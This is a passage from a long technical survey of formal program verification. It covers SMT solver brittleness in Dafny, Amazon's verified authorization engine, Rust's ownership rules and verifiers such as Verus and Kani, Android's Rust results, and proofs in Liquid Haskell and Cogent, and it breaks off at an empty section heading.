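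Brittleness comes largely from how solvers handle statements that begin "for every". The invariant of `largest` covers every index seen so far, and the solver has to pick the index that completes the proof. A large program gives it thousands of such statements and endless ways to apply them. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sundance* that existing solvers make these choices with many interacting heuristics, which largely determine how well the solvers perform on large problems. A small change to the program can lead the solver to make different choices, and it may run out of time.

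Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured the effect by shuffling the order of statements in solver queries, which does not change their meaning, and timing 60,000 variants. The share of unstable queries ranged from zero to 29%, depending on the solver and the type of query, and harder queries tended to be less stable. The queries came from other kinds of tools, but one of the two solvers was Z3, which Dafny normally uses.

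Participants found proofs about a whole system harder than proofs about its parts, even though Dafny checks each method separately. The number of facts sent to the solver grew as they moved from small lemmas to the main theorems, and some queries reached gigabytes. One participant doubted that the proofs would still work if the project were twice as big.

The usual remedy is to give the solver less to do. Participants split proofs into small lemmas, spelled out intermediate steps, and marked definitions as `opaque`, which hides them except where a proof reveals them. One wanted Dafny to be "as stupid as possible" so that its proofs would be easy to check. But each small method needs its own contract, which makes the program harder to reorganise.

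A simpler solver might be easier to understand and trust. Z3 has 519,367 lines of code, and researchers have found bugs in it. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark on which AI models do better in Dafny than in Lean, notes that Dafny's automation depends on trusting this large body of code. Shah and colleagues wrote a solver called Sundance in 13,612 lines. Whenever it reports that no counterexample exists, it also produces a proof that another program can check. Sundance solved 73.7% of 11,674 Dafny queries, while Z3 could solve nearly all of them because they came from projects already verified with it.

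### Review, testing and weak specifications

Verification made code reviews longer, even though nobody needs to review a proof that a machine has checked. A change could affect the specification, the Dafny code and its translation into Java or Go, and one participant said there was three times as much to check as usual. Several participants read the translated code because the translator is unverified. One had verified a subroutine that then failed its tests because the translator had produced the wrong code.

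Every participant who had built substantial verified software also tested it, partly to find errors in specifications. Programmers often write contracts for outside libraries, and Dafny accepts these contracts without proof. In one project, somebody changed a library without updating its contract, so later proofs relied on a false statement.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. Their tool shows that a specification is weak by changing the program, checking that the new version still verifies, and finding an input for which the two versions give different results. In one example, a method computes how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition requires only that the number is not negative. The tool replaced the whole body with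 `result := 0`, which still verified. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

Of 3,910 verified methods from two benchmark collections, 3,323 had weak specifications. Some specifications are deliberately weak because any of several answers may be acceptable. Benchmark programs are also not industrial software, but real systems have similar gaps. IronFleet, a set of distributed systems that Microsoft researchers verified in Dafny, handled each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. Other researchers removed the check for duplicate requests, and the faulty program still passed verification.

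### Changing verified code

Participants valued verification most when they had to change a program. If a faster version still meets the old specification, the code that calls it will still work, so engineers attempted optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky. Two participants also removed run-time checks on arguments because Dafny had proved that every caller passed valid ones. When a change did alter behaviour, the failed proofs showed which parts of the program it affected.

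A team sees these gains only after it has a verified first version, and they are largest when the specification stays the same. New features can still require long repairs to the proof, as they did for seL4.

### Amazon's authorization engine

The largest published test of these benefits is a program that decides whether each request to Amazon Web Services may go ahead. It serves more than 200 services and runs about a billion times per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon replaced the program's old Java engine over four years. Engineers had become reluctant to change that engine because any mistake could affect a great many customers. They considered verifying the Java code directly, but the available tools handled its exceptions and mutable objects poorly, so they rewrote the engine in Dafny and translated the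 result into Java.

The specification is a simple program that returns an explicit denial if any policy denies the request. Otherwise it allows the request if some policy allows it, and denies it by default if none does. The team proved 52 lemmas about the specification, including that a denial always overrides a permission. They then wrote faster code and proved that it gives the same answers. For example, the specification for matching text against a pattern with wildcards tries every possibility, which can take exponential time. The fast version takes at most quadratic time, and 111 of its 220 lines are ghost code.

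| Part of the new engine | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification and proofs in Dafny | 11,570 |
| Descriptions of Java libraries, accepted without proof | 1,557 |
| Implementation in Dafny | 2,751 |
| Java code produced from it | 3,303 |

The first two rows add up to almost five lines for each line of implementation, compared with 23 for seL4. Specification, implementation and proofs together took about a third of the effort, and testing took another third. The rest went into a new translator, because the standard one produced slow Java code that reviewers found hard to read. The new translator is unverified, so the team tested it heavily and had people review its output.

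The team checked the specification by comparing both engines on the same requests. Early tests with generated data exposed 13 differences. Throughout 2023 the new engine ran alongside the old one on real requests, starting with 0.1% and eventually covering all of them. This revealed seven more differences, all due to errors or gaps in the specification. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, which occasionally changed a decision. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests, and Amazon switched to it in 2024 without incident.

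The new engine is about three times as fast. Some of the speedup came from the rewrite, which a team could have done without proofs, but verification let the engineers keep optimising during the trial, and they detected no new errors.

Brittleness was a serious problem here too. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, which delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team reduced the number of brittle proof conditions from 41 to 4, mainly by relying less on automation. This lengthened the proofs in the text-processing module from 300 lines to 1,100.

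### How much expertise automation replaces

*A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* (2017) describes Dafny as easy to learn, with a verifier that carries out the proof steps automatically. This automation saves work. Wayne reports that IronFleet's 5,000 lines of verified code took 3.7 person-years, a much faster rate than seL4's. Two of the engineers Mugnier and colleagues interviewed had no graduate degree but had worked on verified cryptographic projects of at least 10,000 lines.

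But both of those engineers had more than ten years of experience, and newcomers find Dafny harder. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) discusses a graduate course whose students liked Dafny overall but found it difficult to learn and use. Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira surveyed 31 users of Dafny, Frama-C and similar tools for *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025). About 65% had trouble designing a proof that the tool would accept, while most had no trouble with loop invariants. Of seven difficulties with proofs, only one was significantly worse for beginners, which was writing the clause that shows a loop or recursion ends. With so few respondents, the survey could easily have missed other differences, and experienced users may attempt harder proofs.

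Amazon's project does not show that ordinary engineers could do the same work unaided. The paper has 38 authors, including Leino and several other verification specialists. According to *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, a talk about the project, many developers who worked on the surrounding code were unfamiliar with formal methods. They could review the readable Java, but other people had to write and maintain the proofs.

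In *Towards making formal methods normal* (2020), Reid, Church and colleagues estimated that well under 1% of developers used formal verification. They argued that most would adopt it only if its benefits outweighed the effort within a week, and suspected that much of it would not do so even within a year. Amazon could justify four years of work because the engine runs a billion times per second, but very few programs run that often.

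## Rust and its ownership rules

Like C, Rust is a language for writing operating systems, browsers, firmware and other programs that manage memory directly. Its designers mainly wanted to prevent memory errors without a garbage collector, while those of SPARK and Dafny were mainly interested in proof. But Rust's rules about memory also remove much of the work of verifying C, and the compiler enforces them in every program, whether or not anyone plans to prove anything about it.

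### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

Every value in Rust has one owner, usually a variable. When execution leaves the block that declared the owner, the program frees the value's memory. Assigning the value to another variable moves it there, and the old variable becomes unusable:

```rust
let s = String::from("nine");
let t = s;            // t now owns the text
println!("{}", s);    // does not compile
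```

If `s` and `t` both owned the text, the program would free the same memory twice. Rust copies integers and other small values instead of moving them, so each variable has its own copy.

Handing over ownership at every function call would be tedious, so a function can also borrow a value through a reference. A shared reference, written `&x`, permits only reading, while a mutable reference, `&mut x`, also permits writing. The part of the compiler that checks references is called the borrow checker. Drodt and Hähnle (2026), in *RustyDL*, reduce its rules to four:

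- At any point, a value has either one mutable reference or any number of shared ones.
- While a reference to a value is in use, no code writes to the value directly.
- While a mutable reference is in use, code can read the value only through that reference.
- The program never frees a value that still has a reference in use.

To apply the last rule, the compiler works out each reference's lifetime, the part of the program in which it has to stay valid:

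```rust
let r;
{
    let m = 9;
    r = &m;
}                     // m ceases to exist here
println!("{}", r);    // does not compile
```

The equivalent C program compiles, and when run it reads memory that may by then hold something else. The compiler can infer most lifetimes, but sometimes the programmer has to state them, for instance when a function takes two references and returns one of them.

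### The largest element in Rust

A Rust version of `largest` can keep the output reference that caused problems in C. The type `&[i32]` is a shared reference to a row of 32-bit integers and includes the row's length, so the caller cannot pass the wrong length.

```rust
fn largest(a: &[i32], out: &mut i32) {
    *out = a[0];
    for i in 1..a.len() {
        if a[i] > *out {
            *out = a[i];
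        }
    }
}
```

The C contract had to require that the array was readable, that `out` pointed to an integer and that the two did not overlap. In safe Rust, the compiler guarantees all three. It also guarantees that the function leaves the array alone, because a shared reference does not permit writing. Here is the call that gave 3 as the largest element of [3, 9, 1]:

```rust
let mut v = [3, 9, 1];
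largest(&v, &mut v[1]);    // does not compile
```

The first argument borrows the whole array for reading, so the second can't borrow one of its elements for writing. The compiler also rejects the harmless `&mut v[0]`. The programmer has to declare a separate variable `m` and write `largest(&v, &mut m)`. The seL4 developers had to ban this kind of call in C.

The other failures remain possible. A call with an empty array compiles, but at run time `a[0]` causes a panic, Rust's term for stopping with an error. That is much better than reading memory that belongs to something else. If the programmer types `<` instead of `>`, the function still compiles but returns the smallest element.

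*The Prusti Project*, by Astrauskas, Bílý and colleagues, gives a less obvious example. A binary search looks for a number in a sorted array by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range, and their version computes the midpoint as `(low + high) / 2`. The Rust compiler accepts this code, even though the sum overflows for a very large array. A similar error went unnoticed for years in Java's standard library. Their verifier, Prusti, reports the overflow without any annotations. It accepts `low + (high - low) / 2`, but needs a loop invariant to prove that the index stays within the array.

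### Treating references as plain values

*Deductive Verification for Rust Programs* (Denis, 2024) uses a short function that copies bytes from one array to another to show what a programmer must specify about memory when verifying C. To verify the C version with a tool called VeriFast, the programmer must state that the arrays occupy separate pieces of accessible memory. The loop invariant divides each array into the part already copied and the part still to be copied, and seven more lines guide the proof through each pass of the loop. The Rust version needs only four annotations in Denis's own verifier, Creusot: the arrays have the same length, the target ends up equal to the source, the index stays in range, and the elements copied so far match.

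The Rust annotations can ignore addresses because a mutable reference gives exclusive access. While `largest` runs, nothing else can read or change the integer behind `out`, so a verifier can treat the function as a calculation that takes the array and the old value of `out` and returns a new value:

out′ = largest(a, out)

A proof about this calculation needs no model of memory, and plain substitution works again because no second name can refer to the same integer.

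References that last longer than one call are harder to handle. Suppose `a` is 0, a mutable reference `x` borrows it, and the program adds 10 through `x`. Creusot reasons about this in three steps:

1. At the start of the borrow, `x` gets a current value, 0, and a final value f, which is still unknown. From here on, `a` also stands for f.
2. The addition changes the current value to 10.
3. When the borrow ends, Creusot adds the assumption that f equals the current value. So f is 10, and `a` is 10 as well.

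Creusot can leave the final value f unknown during the borrow because no code can read `a` until the borrow ends. Denis calls the method subtle and hard to justify, since justifying it requires showing that a suitable final value always exists.

Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2024), in *Verus*, measured how much ownership helps verification, using a program that repeatedly adds elements to four linked lists. The verifier must prove that changing one list doesn't affect the others. Dafny's verification time grew sharply with the number of additions, while their own Rust verifier, Verus, took about 1.6 milliseconds more per addition.

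Ownership explains only part of this difference. Verus verified a single linked list in 0.66 seconds and Dafny in 3.83, but Prusti, which also relies on Rust's rules, took 18.8. Verus sends its solver much smaller formulas. It also applies "for every" statements more sparingly; these are a major source of brittle proofs in Dafny. This means more work for users at the start of a project, because they sometimes have to specify when the solver should apply such a statement.

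### Six verification projects

Some code cannot follow the ownership rules, for example when it communicates with hardware. Rust lets programmers put such code in blocks marked `unsafe`, where they can use raw pointers, which work like pointers in C. The main verification projects differ in how much of this code they cover:

| Project | What it can prove | What it trusts besides the specification |
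|---|---|---|
| RustBelt | The core type rules are sound, even with unsafe code behind safe interfaces | The match between its model and real Rust, and the Rocq proof checker |
| Verus | Programs meet their contracts, including concurrent code and some unsafe code | Verus, the Z3 solver and the Rust compiler |
| Creusot | Mostly safe code meets its contracts | The translation into a functional program, the solvers and the compiler |
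| Prusti | Safe code never panics and meets any contracts supplied | The translation into a verification language, the solver and the compiler |
| Aeneas | Safe code has properties stated in Lean | The translation into Lean, Lean's proof checker and the compiler |
| Kani | Code, including unsafe code, is free of several kinds of undefined behaviour | Kani, its model checker and the compiler |

RustBelt is a proof about the language, while the others are tools for proving things about particular programs. As Denis explains, its main theorem is that a function that satisfies the type rules never reaches an operation with no defined result. The type rules alone cannot show that a library containing unsafe code is safe, so RustBelt defines in logic what each type guarantees. Anyone who proves that a library's unsafe code provides these guarantees can add the library without redoing the rest of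 the proof. The theorem covers a simplified model of Rust, and it does not show that `largest` returns the largest element.

Aeneas translates each Rust function into a mathematical function in Lean. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, explain that the Lean version has three possible outcomes: a value, a panic or a run that never ends. A proof that `largest` returns a value therefore has to assume that the array is not empty.

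Drodt and Hähnle object that tools of this kind depend on a complicated translation. If the translation is wrong, a correct proof may describe a program that differs from the original. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis of Hax, an alternative to Aeneas, that found differences between some Rust code and its translation. They limited their own use of Hax to simple functions that it translates reliably.

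### The cost of proof in Verus

Several research groups have verified substantial systems in Verus. The counts below come from Lattuada and colleagues and from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Atmosphere* describes their microkernel of the same name.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof-to-code ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSMo, a security module for virtual machines | 7,915 | 16,101 | 2.0 |
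| IronKV, a distributed data store | 1,533 | 4,509 | 2.9 |
| Atmosphere, a microkernel | 6,048 | 20,098 | 3.3 |
| Log for persistent memory | 739 | 2,913 | 3.9 |
| Memory allocator | 3,178 | 13,703 | 4.3 |
| Node Replication, a concurrency library | 736 | 5,237 | 7.1 |
| Page table for the NrOS operating system | 400 | 5,329 | 13.3 |

These ratios are all well below seL4's 23. Verifying Atmosphere took about 1.5 person-years, compared with 11 for seL4, excluding work on seL4's tools. But the seL4 team was the first to verify such a kernel, and Atmosphere runs only one system call at a time, which simplifies the proof. Atmosphere's developers also trust about 3,000 lines of unverified Rust code, mostly for starting up and controlling the hardware. The counts are also not fully comparable, because Atmosphere's lines of proof include its specification, whereas Lattuada and colleagues count trusted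 specifications separately.

Two systems give a fairer comparison because other researchers had already verified them in Dafny or a variant of it. When Lattuada and colleagues moved them to Verus, the ratio fell from 4.2 to 2.9 for IronKV and from 10.7 to 7.1 for Node Replication. A second version usually benefits from the first, so Verus may account for only part of the drop.

A program's design can affect the effort of proving it correct as much as the choice of tool. The page tables in Atmosphere and NrOS do much the same job, and both teams used Verus, but the proof-to-code ratio is 4.4 for Atmosphere's and 13.3 for NrOS's. NrOS follows Rust's usual nested ownership, where each level of the table owns the next, so a proof has to work down through the levels. Atmosphere keeps the proof's information about all levels in one place. Its proof that adding an entry leaves the others unchanged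 takes about 30 lines, compared with about 200 for NrOS.

Gordon (2025) points out that most teams write their code from scratch with proof in mind. This seems to improve the ratio, but it is weak evidence of how well Verus would work on existing software.

AI models can now write much of this proof. In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) removed the proofs of 849 functions and lemmas from eight Verus projects and asked models to write new ones. The original proofs averaged 54 lines, almost none of them loop invariants, because systems code contains few loops. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, completed 94% of the tasks, at an average cost of about $14 per task. For 460 of the tasks, the researchers also removed the helper lemmas the developers had used. The model still completed 87% of these, but only 41% in the hardest project, at $96 per task.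 It didn't have to write the specifications, which averaged 498 lines per task.

### Rust in Android

Most Rust developers never use a verifier, so for them the benefit comes from the compiler alone. In Google's *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports that memory-safety errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The usual industry figure is about 70%.

| Measure | Rust | C and C++ |
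|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | 0.2 | About 1,000 |
| Share of medium and large changes later withdrawn | About a quarter of the C++ rate | – |
| Time in code review | About 25% less than C++ | – |
| Revisions for changes of similar size | About 20% fewer than C++ | – |

Vander Stoep compared the speed and stability of Rust and C++ using changes of similar size by Google's Android developers, many of whom work in both. This removes some sources of bias, but nobody assigned tasks to languages at random. Teams may choose Rust for new, self-contained components and keep C++ for changes to old code that much else depends on, and such changes are riskier in any language. Developers who volunteer to use Rust may also be more careful than average.

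The vulnerability rate for Rust is based on a single case in about five million lines, a buffer overflow in an image library that Google fixed before release. With five more such cases, the rate would still be about 800 times lower than for C and C++. A greater problem is that the C and C++ figure is historical, so researchers and attackers have had longer to search that code, and some errors in the newer Rust code may still be undiscovered.

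These figures are weak evidence of how hard Rust is to learn. Review times and withdrawals cover only what happens after a developer submits a change, so they exclude the hours spent getting it past the borrow checker and the people who gave up. In a 2022 survey, Google engineers reported that Rust code was easier to review and more likely to be correct. Review times improved considerably between 2023 and 2024. Vander Stoep suspects this was because the Android team had gained experience, which would mean the team needed time to get the full benefit of Rust.

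The ownership rules also make some routine changes to code harder. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (Britton, Pak and Potanin, 2026) studies one of the most common changes, moving part of a long function into a new one. In Java, a tool can usually turn the variables involved into parameters. In Rust, the move can change what owns a value or how many references to it exist at once, so code that worked may no longer compile. Britton and colleagues built a tool that repairs the new function's lifetimes and parameters. The difficulty recurs, since most developers in a survey they cite restructured code at least weekly.

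### Unsafe code

An unsafe block permits five operations that the compiler can't check, including following a raw pointer and calling a function marked unsafe. The borrow checker still applies to ordinary references inside the block. A programmer could use an unsafe block in `largest` to read the first element without checking the index. If the array were empty, the program would then read memory outside it, as in C.

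About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and the buffer overflow was in one of them. Vander Stoep argues that even this code has fewer errors per line than C or C++. Possible reasons are that most of Rust's checks still apply, that programmers keep unsafe code behind small interfaces, and that reviewers examine it more closely.

Almost every Rust program also depends on unsafe code in the standard library. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026) count about 7,500 unsafe functions in the library and another 3,000 safe functions that contain unsafe code. In three years, developers reported more than 74 errors that broke the guarantees of safe Rust. Since November 2024, Amazon, the Rust Foundation and outside contributors have been trying to prove that the library has no undefined behaviour.

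Their main tool, Kani, calls a function with symbols that stand for all possible inputs and explores every path through the code. It unrolls loops up to a limit and reports a failure if a loop could run longer, unless the programmer supplies a loop invariant. By March 2026, contributors had written 725 tests for Kani by hand. A program then generated 16,748 more, of which 11,970 passed. Of those, 10,194 were for safe functions and only 806 were for unsafe ones.

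A failed test does not necessarily reveal a bug, because many unsafe functions work only if the caller meets some condition. Somebody has to write that condition as a contract before Kani can prove anything useful. Cook and colleagues had verified 989 of the library's nearly 34,000 functions against contracts. Kani does not check for data races, where two threads use the same memory without coordination, or for violations of the aliasing rules that unsafe code must follow. VeriFast does check those rules, but contributors have to write its proofs by hand and had completed just over 50.

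### Structures with cycles

In a doubly linked list, each element points to the next and previous ones, so most elements have two others pointing to them. This does not fit a rule of one owner per value, which is why SPARK excludes such lists. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) describes the ways around this in Rust. Programmers can use raw pointers, use pointers that count the references to each element, or store the elements in an array and link them by position.

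Storing a list's elements in an array satisfies the borrow checker but brings back a form of aliasing, because two links can hold the same array position and the compiler doesn't track this. The proof therefore has to establish how changing one element affects the list, because the verifier can't determine this on its own. Antoneac and colleagues had the AI model Claude write a Verus proof for such a list. The first version contained 75 statements that Verus accepted without proof. After several rounds, 11 remained, all about how the links relate to the order of the list.

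Verus can handle raw pointers through permissions that exist only in the proof. Creating an object creates a permission to use it, and code that follows a pointer must supply the matching permission. Code cannot copy a permission, and freeing the object uses up its permission, so verified code cannot access the object afterwards. With this method, Lattuada and colleagues verified a doubly linked list that can grow and shrink at both ends, and Verus checked it in 1.15 seconds.

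Chen and colleagues went further and used raw pointers throughout Atmosphere, almost as they would in C. They still relied on ownership, but to track permissions instead of the objects themselves. They also proved that the kernel never leaks memory, which Rust's type system does not guarantee.

### An unfinished definition of the language

A proof about a program needs an exact definition of what the program means. Rust has no complete formal specification, so Astrauskas and colleagues treated the compiler as the working definition and built the verifier Prusti on the compiler's internal representations of programs. This keeps Prusti consistent with the compiler, but a mistake in the compiler can become part of the definition.

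The details are least settled for unsafe code. Researchers have proposed two formal models, Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows, of how raw pointers and references may overlap. In *Corten*, Farka, Abate and colleagues (2026) base their definition of Rust on the Rust Reference, the language's descriptive manual. They are still proving, one language feature at a time, that their rules for reasoning agree with that definition. Their main case study is a memory allocator of about 300 lines.

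## Haskell, pure functions and refinement types

Rust restricts which parts of a program may change a piece of memory at any moment. An ordinary Haskell function is pure, which means that its result depends only on its arguments and that calling it has no other effect, such as changing memory. SPARK's functions are also pure, but its procedures are not.

Haskell programs have to read input and print results, and their types show where they do so. The action `getLine`, which reads a line of input, has the type `IO String`, which means that running it produces text and may affect the outside world. A function of type `String -> Int` cannot print anything or read a file. If a programmer later wants it to do either, its type has to change, and the types of the functions that call it usually have to change too.

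### Proof by substitution

In Haskell, `x : xs` is the list whose first element is `x` and whose remaining elements are `xs`. The function `map` applies another function to every element:

```haskell
map f []       = []
map f (x : xs) = f x : map f xs
```

These lines are equations, so anyone reasoning about the program can replace one side with the other wherever it occurs. Suppose we want to prove that applying g to every element and then f to every result gives the same list as a single pass that does both:

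map f (map g xs) = map (f . g) xs

Here `f . g` means "first g, then f". For the empty list, both sides are empty. For a longer list, we assume that the claim holds for `xs` and prove it for `x : xs`:

```
  map f (map g (x : xs))
= map f (g x : map g xs)        definition of map
= f (g x) : map f (map g xs)    definition of map
= f (g x) : map (f . g) xs      the claim for xs
= map (f . g) (x : xs)          definition of map
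```

A compiler can use this equation to replace two passes through a list with one. In most other languages, this replacement could change what the program does. If f and g each print a message, the two-pass version prints all of g's messages before any of f's, while the single pass alternates between them. Haskell's type checker rejects `f . g` for such functions because g returns an `IO` action where f expects a plain value.

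### What a general type guarantees

Some Haskell types say a great deal about a function before anyone reads its code. Consider a function r of type `[x] -> [x]`, where `x` stands for any type at all. It takes a list and returns a list of the same type. It could reverse the list, drop elements or repeat them. It cannot sort them or add one to each, because it has no way to compare or calculate with values of an unknown type. This property is called parametricity. In *Theorems for free*, Wadler derived an equation from it that holds for every such r and every f that always returns a result:

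map f (r xs) = r (map f xs)

With this equation, one test can amount to a proof. Suppose r turns [0, 1, 2] into [2, 1, 0], and let f be a function that maps 0 to a, 1 to b and 2 to c. Then:

r [a, b, c] = r (map f [0, 1, 2]) = map f (r [0, 1, 2]) = map f [2, 1, 0] = [c, b, a]

So r reverses every list of three elements, whatever they are. Lists of other lengths need their own tests, since r can still count.

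### The largest element in Haskell

The plain version of `largest` has one equation for a list with a single element and another for longer lists:

```haskell
largest :: [Int] -> Int
largest [x]        = x
largest (x:y:rest) = max x (largest (y:rest))
```

The function does not write to anything, so the overlap that caused trouble in C cannot occur. But neither equation covers the empty list, so `largest []` compiles but crashes when run. The type guarantees only that any result is an integer.

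The second version uses a list type that has no empty value. `NonEmpty`, from the standard library, consists of one element, the symbol `:|` and an ordinary list:

```haskell
largest :: NonEmpty Int -> Int
largest (x :| [])       = x
largest (x :| (y:rest)) = max x (largest (y :| rest))
```

The compiler now rejects a call with an empty list, without using a solver. The function is no harder to write, but callers with an ordinary list have to convert it first and decide what to do if it is empty. Ordinary list functions also don't accept a `NonEmpty`.

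The third version keeps ordinary lists and adds a refinement type, an ordinary type narrowed by a logical condition. Liquid Haskell, an add-on to the Haskell compiler GHC, reads refinements from special comments and checks them with an SMT solver:

```haskell
{-@ largest :: {xs:[Int] | len xs > 0} -> Int @-}
```

The code below this line is the same as in the plain version. Liquid Haskell has to prove three things about it, which its solver does without help. The missing case for the empty list never arises, because `len xs` cannot be both zero and greater than zero. The inner call receives a non-empty list, because 1 + `len rest` is greater than zero. The function terminates, because each call receives a list one element shorter than the one before.

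Callers also have to convert values less often than with `NonEmpty`. Refinements work like subsets, so callers can pass a list with more than two elements wherever the program needs a non-empty one. Domínguez and Spiwack consider this one of the main advantages of refinement types over encoding the same facts in ordinary types (*Refinement-Types Driven Development*, 2025).

None of the three versions proves that the result is the largest element. If the programmer typed `min` instead of `max`, all three would still pass. To rule this out, the refinement must state that no element exceeds the result. SPARK programmers can write this with "for all", but refinements have no such quantifier, a limitation that *Liquid Amortization* (2024) also mentions. The programmer has to define the condition as a recursive function and use it in the type:

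```haskell
{-@ reflect upTo @-}
upTo :: [Int] -> Int -> Bool
upTo []     m = True
upTo (x:xs) m = x <= m && upTo xs m

{-@ largest :: {xs:[Int] | len xs > 0} -> {m:Int | upTo xs m} @-}
```

The solver now needs the fact that if no element exceeds m, then none exceeds any number larger than m. It cannot derive this by itself, because the proof requires induction. In Liquid Haskell, the programmer writes the proof as another recursive function and calls it in `largest` where the solver needs the fact.

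The other half of SPARK's postcondition, that the result is one of the elements, follows from a more general type. If `largest` has the type `Ord a => [a] -> a`, it works for any type whose values can be compared, and comparing is all it can do with them. Given a list of integers, it can only return one of those integers, crash or run forever.

### Proofs about existing libraries

In *From Safety To Termination And Back* (2014), Vazou, Seidel and Jhala used Liquid Haskell to check 10,204 lines of widely used libraries for lists, maps, sorting, byte arrays and text. They wrote 1,652 lines of specifications, plus hints amounting to 4.5% of the code, or about one line of annotation for every five lines of code. A full check took 37 minutes. Of the 520 recursive functions, the tool proved without help that 67% terminate, and another 30% needed a hint or an extra parameter. The researchers marked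 the remaining 18 as possibly running forever, though they suspected that six of these do terminate.

The work also exposed a bug in the standard text library. One function applies a given operation to each character of a text and stores the results in an array, where each character takes one or two 16-bit units. The code checked that there was room for the old character, then stored the new one. If the new character needed two units and only one was left, the function wrote past the end of the array.

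In *Ready, Set, Verify!*, Breitner, Spector-Zabusky and colleagues (2018) wanted to prove more. Their tool, hs-to-coq, translates Haskell into the language of the proof assistant Rocq. They applied it to the unmodified code of the two set modules in `containers`, a library that more than 4,000 public Haskell packages depended on. They took specifications from several sources to avoid specifying only what was easy to prove. One source was the library's own tests, which check properties on random inputs. The tool turned these properties into theorems about all inputs.

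They verified 1,202 lines of Haskell with 8.5 lines of proof per line of code, not counting about 4,400 lines of general theory about integers, lists and orderings. They found no bugs in the code, but they did find a gap in a function that the test suite used to check whether a set was well formed. They also noticed a simplification that made the union of two sets 4% faster. The absence of bugs is less surprising given the library's age. Another researcher had discovered in 2010 that an earlier version could produce unbalanced trees.

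The two projects give a rough idea of how much more work a stronger specification takes, because both verified a module based on the same kind of balanced tree. Vazou and colleagues added 185 lines of annotations to 1,396 lines of the map module, and proved that its operations terminate and keep the keys in order. For the set module, Breitner and colleagues needed 7.1 lines of proof per line of code. They also proved that trees stay balanced and that inserting an element adds only that element. Part of the difference comes from the tools, since Rocq automates less than an SMT solver.

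The trusted base of hs-to-coq is large. Haskell has no formal definition, so nobody can prove that the translation is faithful. As a check, Breitner and colleagues translated the Rocq code back into Haskell, where it passed the library's original tests. They also replaced machine integers with unbounded ones, which assumes that no set is large enough for its size to overflow. The method does not cover speed or memory use, which are the reason much of the library's code is complicated.

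### Cogent, a functional language for file systems

Some of seL4's developers later designed Cogent, a functional language without the large runtime system that had ruled out Haskell for the kernel. Its compiler translates each program into C code and also produces a description of the program as pure functions in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, with a proof that the C code matches the description. Isabelle checks the proof, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Anything they prove about the pure functions also holds for the C code.

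Pure functions normally create new data instead of changing the old, which is slow and leaves unused memory that must be reclaimed. Cogent avoids this with a rule similar to Rust's ownership. Each changeable object has only one usable pointer at a time, and a function that updates the object uses up the old pointer and returns a new one. No code can read the old version after that, so the C code can safely overwrite it. If a programmer forgets to free an object, the program does not compile.

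Cogent has no loops or recursion, so every function written in it terminates. Programmers use a C library for loops and for data structures that need several pointers to one object. According to microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post by one of the researchers, these restrictions would have pushed much of a kernel's code into such libraries. The team therefore chose file systems instead.

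In *COGENT*, Amani, Hixon and colleagues (2016) describe two file systems written in Cogent: a version of Linux's ext2 and a new one for flash memory called BilbyFs. They proved that two BilbyFs operations, writing pending changes to flash memory and looking up a file's record, meet a 239-line specification. The proof covered 1,350 lines of Cogent and took about 13,000 lines and 9.25 person-months. It revealed six defects in code that the team had already tested and benchmarked.

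By their count, this is 0.69 person-months per 100 lines, compared with 1.65 for seL4. Most of the reduction came from things they no longer had to prove, such as seL4's invariants about overlapping objects and valid pointers, which Cogent's types guarantee. But the comparison is between different kinds of program, and the proof covers only two operations, not a whole file system. It also assumes that a write to flash memory either succeeds completely or changes nothing, which real hardware does not ensure. Most of the C library was unverified, although *Overcoming Restraint (2021)* later showed how to combine proofs about such C functions with Cogent's own.

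The file systems were almost as fast as their C equivalents when a physical disk was the bottleneck. In a test that imitated a busy mail server and kept all files in memory, ext2 took 21 seconds, compared with 10 for the C version, and BilbyFs took 10, compared with 6. Renaming a file involves a source and a target directory, which are often the same one. Cogent bans aliasing, so a program cannot have two names for one directory, and the developer had to write the operation twice, which added about 150 lines.

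### Why laziness makes termination matter

Haskell is lazy, which means it computes a value only when something needs it. Methods from other languages did not carry over unchanged to Liquid Haskell, though Vazou and colleagues expected them to when they began work on it. This shortened version of their example shows the problem. `Nat` is the type of integers that are zero or greater.

```haskell
{-@ below :: n:Nat -> {v:Nat | v < n} @-}
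below n = if n > 0 then n - 1 else below n

main = let z = 0
           x = below 0
       in  print (2014 `div` z)
```

According to its type, `below` returns a natural number smaller than n. No such number exists when n = 0, and the function calls itself forever. A checker that ignores termination accepts this, because the function never returns a wrong answer. The checker then assumes that x is at least 0 and less than 0. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that z is not zero, so the checker accepts the division.

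In most languages this reasoning is harmless, because the program would run forever computing x and never reach the division. Haskell skips the computation because the value of x is never used, so the program divides by zero and crashes. Liquid Haskell therefore has to prove that a function terminates before it can rely on the function's refinement. Programmers can turn the termination check off, but then a proof may be invalid.

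### Escape hatches

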